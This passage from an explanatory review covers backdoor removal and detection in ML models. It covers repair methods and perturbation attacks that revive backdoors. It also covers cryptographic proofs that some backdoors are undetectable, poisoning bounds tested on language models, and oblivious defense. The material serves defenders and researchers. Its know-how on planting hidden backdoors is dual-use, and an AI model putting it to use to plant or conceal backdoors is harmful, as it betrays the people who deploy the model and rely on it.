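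To see why, they mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original in varying proportions. For most repairs, an equal mixture raised the ASR by more than 20 points. After a repair with the real trigger, the ASR of an equal mixture was still 2% or less, and the backdoor stayed largely inactive until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. The other repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, which leaves the model close to one in which the trigger still works.

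Min, Qin and colleagues used this to design a better repair, called Path-Aware Minimization. It computes each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, which pushes the repaired model further away from it. The average attack success rate after retraining was below 5% on CIFAR10 but reached 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, more than the drop of around 2% that the paper reports overall.

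An attacker may not need to retrain the defender's model. The researchers also trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images, so that the repaired model would respond as its retrained version did. These changes raised the ASR by an average of 66 points. Building the network required a retrained copy of the repaired model, which an outside attacker may not have, but changes designed for one repair method also worked on others, with an average ASR of 32%. An early version also fooled clean models, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. As with natural triggers, a successful attack on the repaired model is weak evidence of a surviving backdoor until the defender has tried the same attack on a clean model.

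These results come from classifiers, and Min, Qin and colleagues leave language and diffusion models to future work. The closest evidence for generative models comes from Jiang and colleagues, who saw backdoors return when they fine-tuned diffusion models after unstructured pruning. That fine-tuning wasn't meant to reteach the trigger, so besides being a way to test removal, it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning later on could bring a backdoor back.

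A defender who tries the retraining test on a generator needs a clean model for comparison. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning can plant a new backdoor with as few as 20 examples, so a repaired model that learned the trigger from 20 examples might be clean. The result would be suspicious if a clean model of the same design needed 200. The test also requires some triggered examples. Because it puts the backdoor back, the defender should run it on a copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards.

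### How the repair changes the tests

Clean fine-tuning, merging, distillation and OrthoPurify don't identify a trigger. This is an advantage during the repair, but it leaves the defender with no trigger to test afterwards. The defender can only sample outputs, search for a trigger or wait for the backdoor to appear. Inversion-based methods do provide a pattern to test, but passing that test is weak evidence because the repair trained or pruned the model specifically to stop it responding to that pattern. A fairer test uses patterns found by new searches from different starting points.

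A repair can also make a detector's thresholds unreliable. Jiang and colleagues used unrepaired models to set their limit on how similar a model's outputs may be. Pruning or heavy fine-tuning might make all of a model's outputs more similar, which could push a clean model over the limit. *Elijah*'s detector learned from example models, and a repaired model may not resemble any of them.

The defender can recalibrate the detector on repaired models. They apply the same repair to a few models known to be clean and a few with practice backdoors, some of which the repair should fail to remove, then check how the detector scores each group. This takes extra computation, and the practice backdoors may be easier to find than the real one.

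Distillation also rules out the weight-mixing test, because the student started from random weights.

The defender should store an untouched copy of the suspect model before starting. They can use it to check whether a search for the backdoor works at all, to mix its weights with those of the repaired model, and to compare the two models' outputs on the same inputs. If someone discovers the real trigger months later, the defender can also use the copy to find out what the trigger did and restart the repair from the original weights. The copy is still dangerous, so it should be kept away from any system that might deploy it by accident.

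### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every test so far can miss a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that for some models this is unavoidable. Their attacker trains a classifier h that labels each input 1 or −1, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input x very slightly into an input x′ such that

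h(x′) = −h(x)

For example, a bank might hire a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm could then charge applicants to learn which small change to the requested amount guarantees approval.

The first of the paper's two kinds of construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. The attacker can add this backdoor to any classifier. If signatures are hard to forge, no efficient program that only queries the backdoored model can find even one input on which that model differs from the original. Someone who sees a few triggered inputs still can't make new ones. The guarantee doesn't hold against a defender who reads the weights.

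The second kind covers that defender, but only for two training methods. One is Random Fourier Features, which passes the data through randomly chosen waves and then fits a simple model to the result. The other trains a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient program can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to the weights, the data and those random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some lattice problems that cryptographers also use to build encryption.

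Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that their signature backdoors can persist through gradient descent, so a defender can't assume that clean fine-tuning would disrupt an undetected backdoor. The paper leaves open whether the backdoors hidden in the random numbers can be made equally persistent.

These results rule out an efficient test that could reliably certify any classifier as clean, whoever trained it. They don't show that most backdoors are undetectable, and the methods above found many of them. Passing every test is a reason to trust a repaired model more, but it doesn't prove that the model is clean.

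### What poisoning alone can't hide

In those proofs, the attacker controls the random numbers or the final model. Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only choose the labels in the training data has less power. The argument treats the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) is 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V and trains a model on them. Let B be a check of whether a model shows the bad behaviour. Then

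h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a learned version of the rule. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and goes off by mistake on a share ε₀ of the others, h is wrong on at most the larger of those shares.

A defender with as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the backdoor's trigger rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant through training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. Both stayed at chance when a secret key made the rule equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem.

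A company that has collected enough triggered prompts from an incident could learn the rule and use it to generate new triggers to test the repaired model. Collecting enough examples is difficult, since an attacker who rarely uses the trigger leaves few behind. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the theoretical number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 for 10% and 6.25 for 30%. Kaneko stresses that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a separate problem from detecting or removing a backdoor.

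### Removal without detection

If a backdoor is impossible to detect, it may still be possible to remove. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random number u and calculates

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

Say n is 100, x is 20, y is 30 and u is 57. The two inner calls give 77 and 73, and their sum is 150, or 50 modulo 100, which is correct. Each call has a 15% chance of error, so all three calls are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Rigging P to give a wrong answer for 20 + 30 in particular wouldn't matter, because the calculation almost never calls P on that sum.

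The paper extends this to models that predict labels. For a numerical label that depends linearly on the input values, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, queries the suspect model at both, and extends the line between the two answers to estimate the label. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. The points have to be sampled so that each on its own looks like an ordinary input, because the model is usually right on those. The defender doesn't need the weights or any new data.

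The guarantee is that the result will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. It has two conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The true labels must be close to a function of a suitable kind. Here the defender has to rely on prior knowledge, and this is the only security assumption in the proof.

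The paper covers linear functions, polynomials, and a class called Fourier-heavy functions, which includes shallow decision trees. For Fourier-heavy functions, the method produces a clean model. For linear functions and polynomials, it cleans one answer at a time and leaves the model unchanged.

The accuracy condition can be strict. In the basic linear method, the suspect model's error on most inputs must be at most 1/(20n) of the error allowed in the final answer. With n = 100 inputs and an allowed error of 1, the limit is 0.0005. An improved version relaxes this limit if the noise in the true labels is harmless, but for polynomials the loss of accuracy grows very quickly with the degree.

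Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input and combines the model's answers, looks similar but gives weaker protection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest it as a partial defence when the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every point near an input, including all its noisy versions. Their own method avoids this by querying points that may be far from the input.

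### Do the proofs reach generative models?

The results in both Goldwasser papers are for models that predict labels, but the warning about undetectable backdoors probably carries over in part to generative models. Rawat and colleagues describe an attack in which a switch sends triggered noise to a second generator. In principle, the attacker could make the switch check a digital signature. A defender with only query access would then have no practical chance of triggering the backdoor, though the switch would still be visible in the model file.

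The method for removal doesn't carry over so easily, because it requires a correct answer for each input and a known rule for calculating that answer from the answers to random other inputs. A GAN has neither. No particular handwritten digit is the right output for a given noise vector, and no formula relates that output to the digits that other vectors produce. A diffusion model comes closer, because each noisy image has a correct average noise to predict, but there is no reason to expect that average to follow a simple polynomial. A language model's answers to random prompts don't determine its answer to a given prompt either.

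For a generator, the nearest thing to proof that the backdoor is gone may come from the training process. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss verified delegation, in which a hired firm proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training algorithm. Their own attack tampers only with random numbers, so the customer would also have to supply those numbers, require proof that the firm drew them fairly, or have several servers generate them jointly. Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proofs could confirm that a firm retrained the model as agreed, but not that the data were free of poison.
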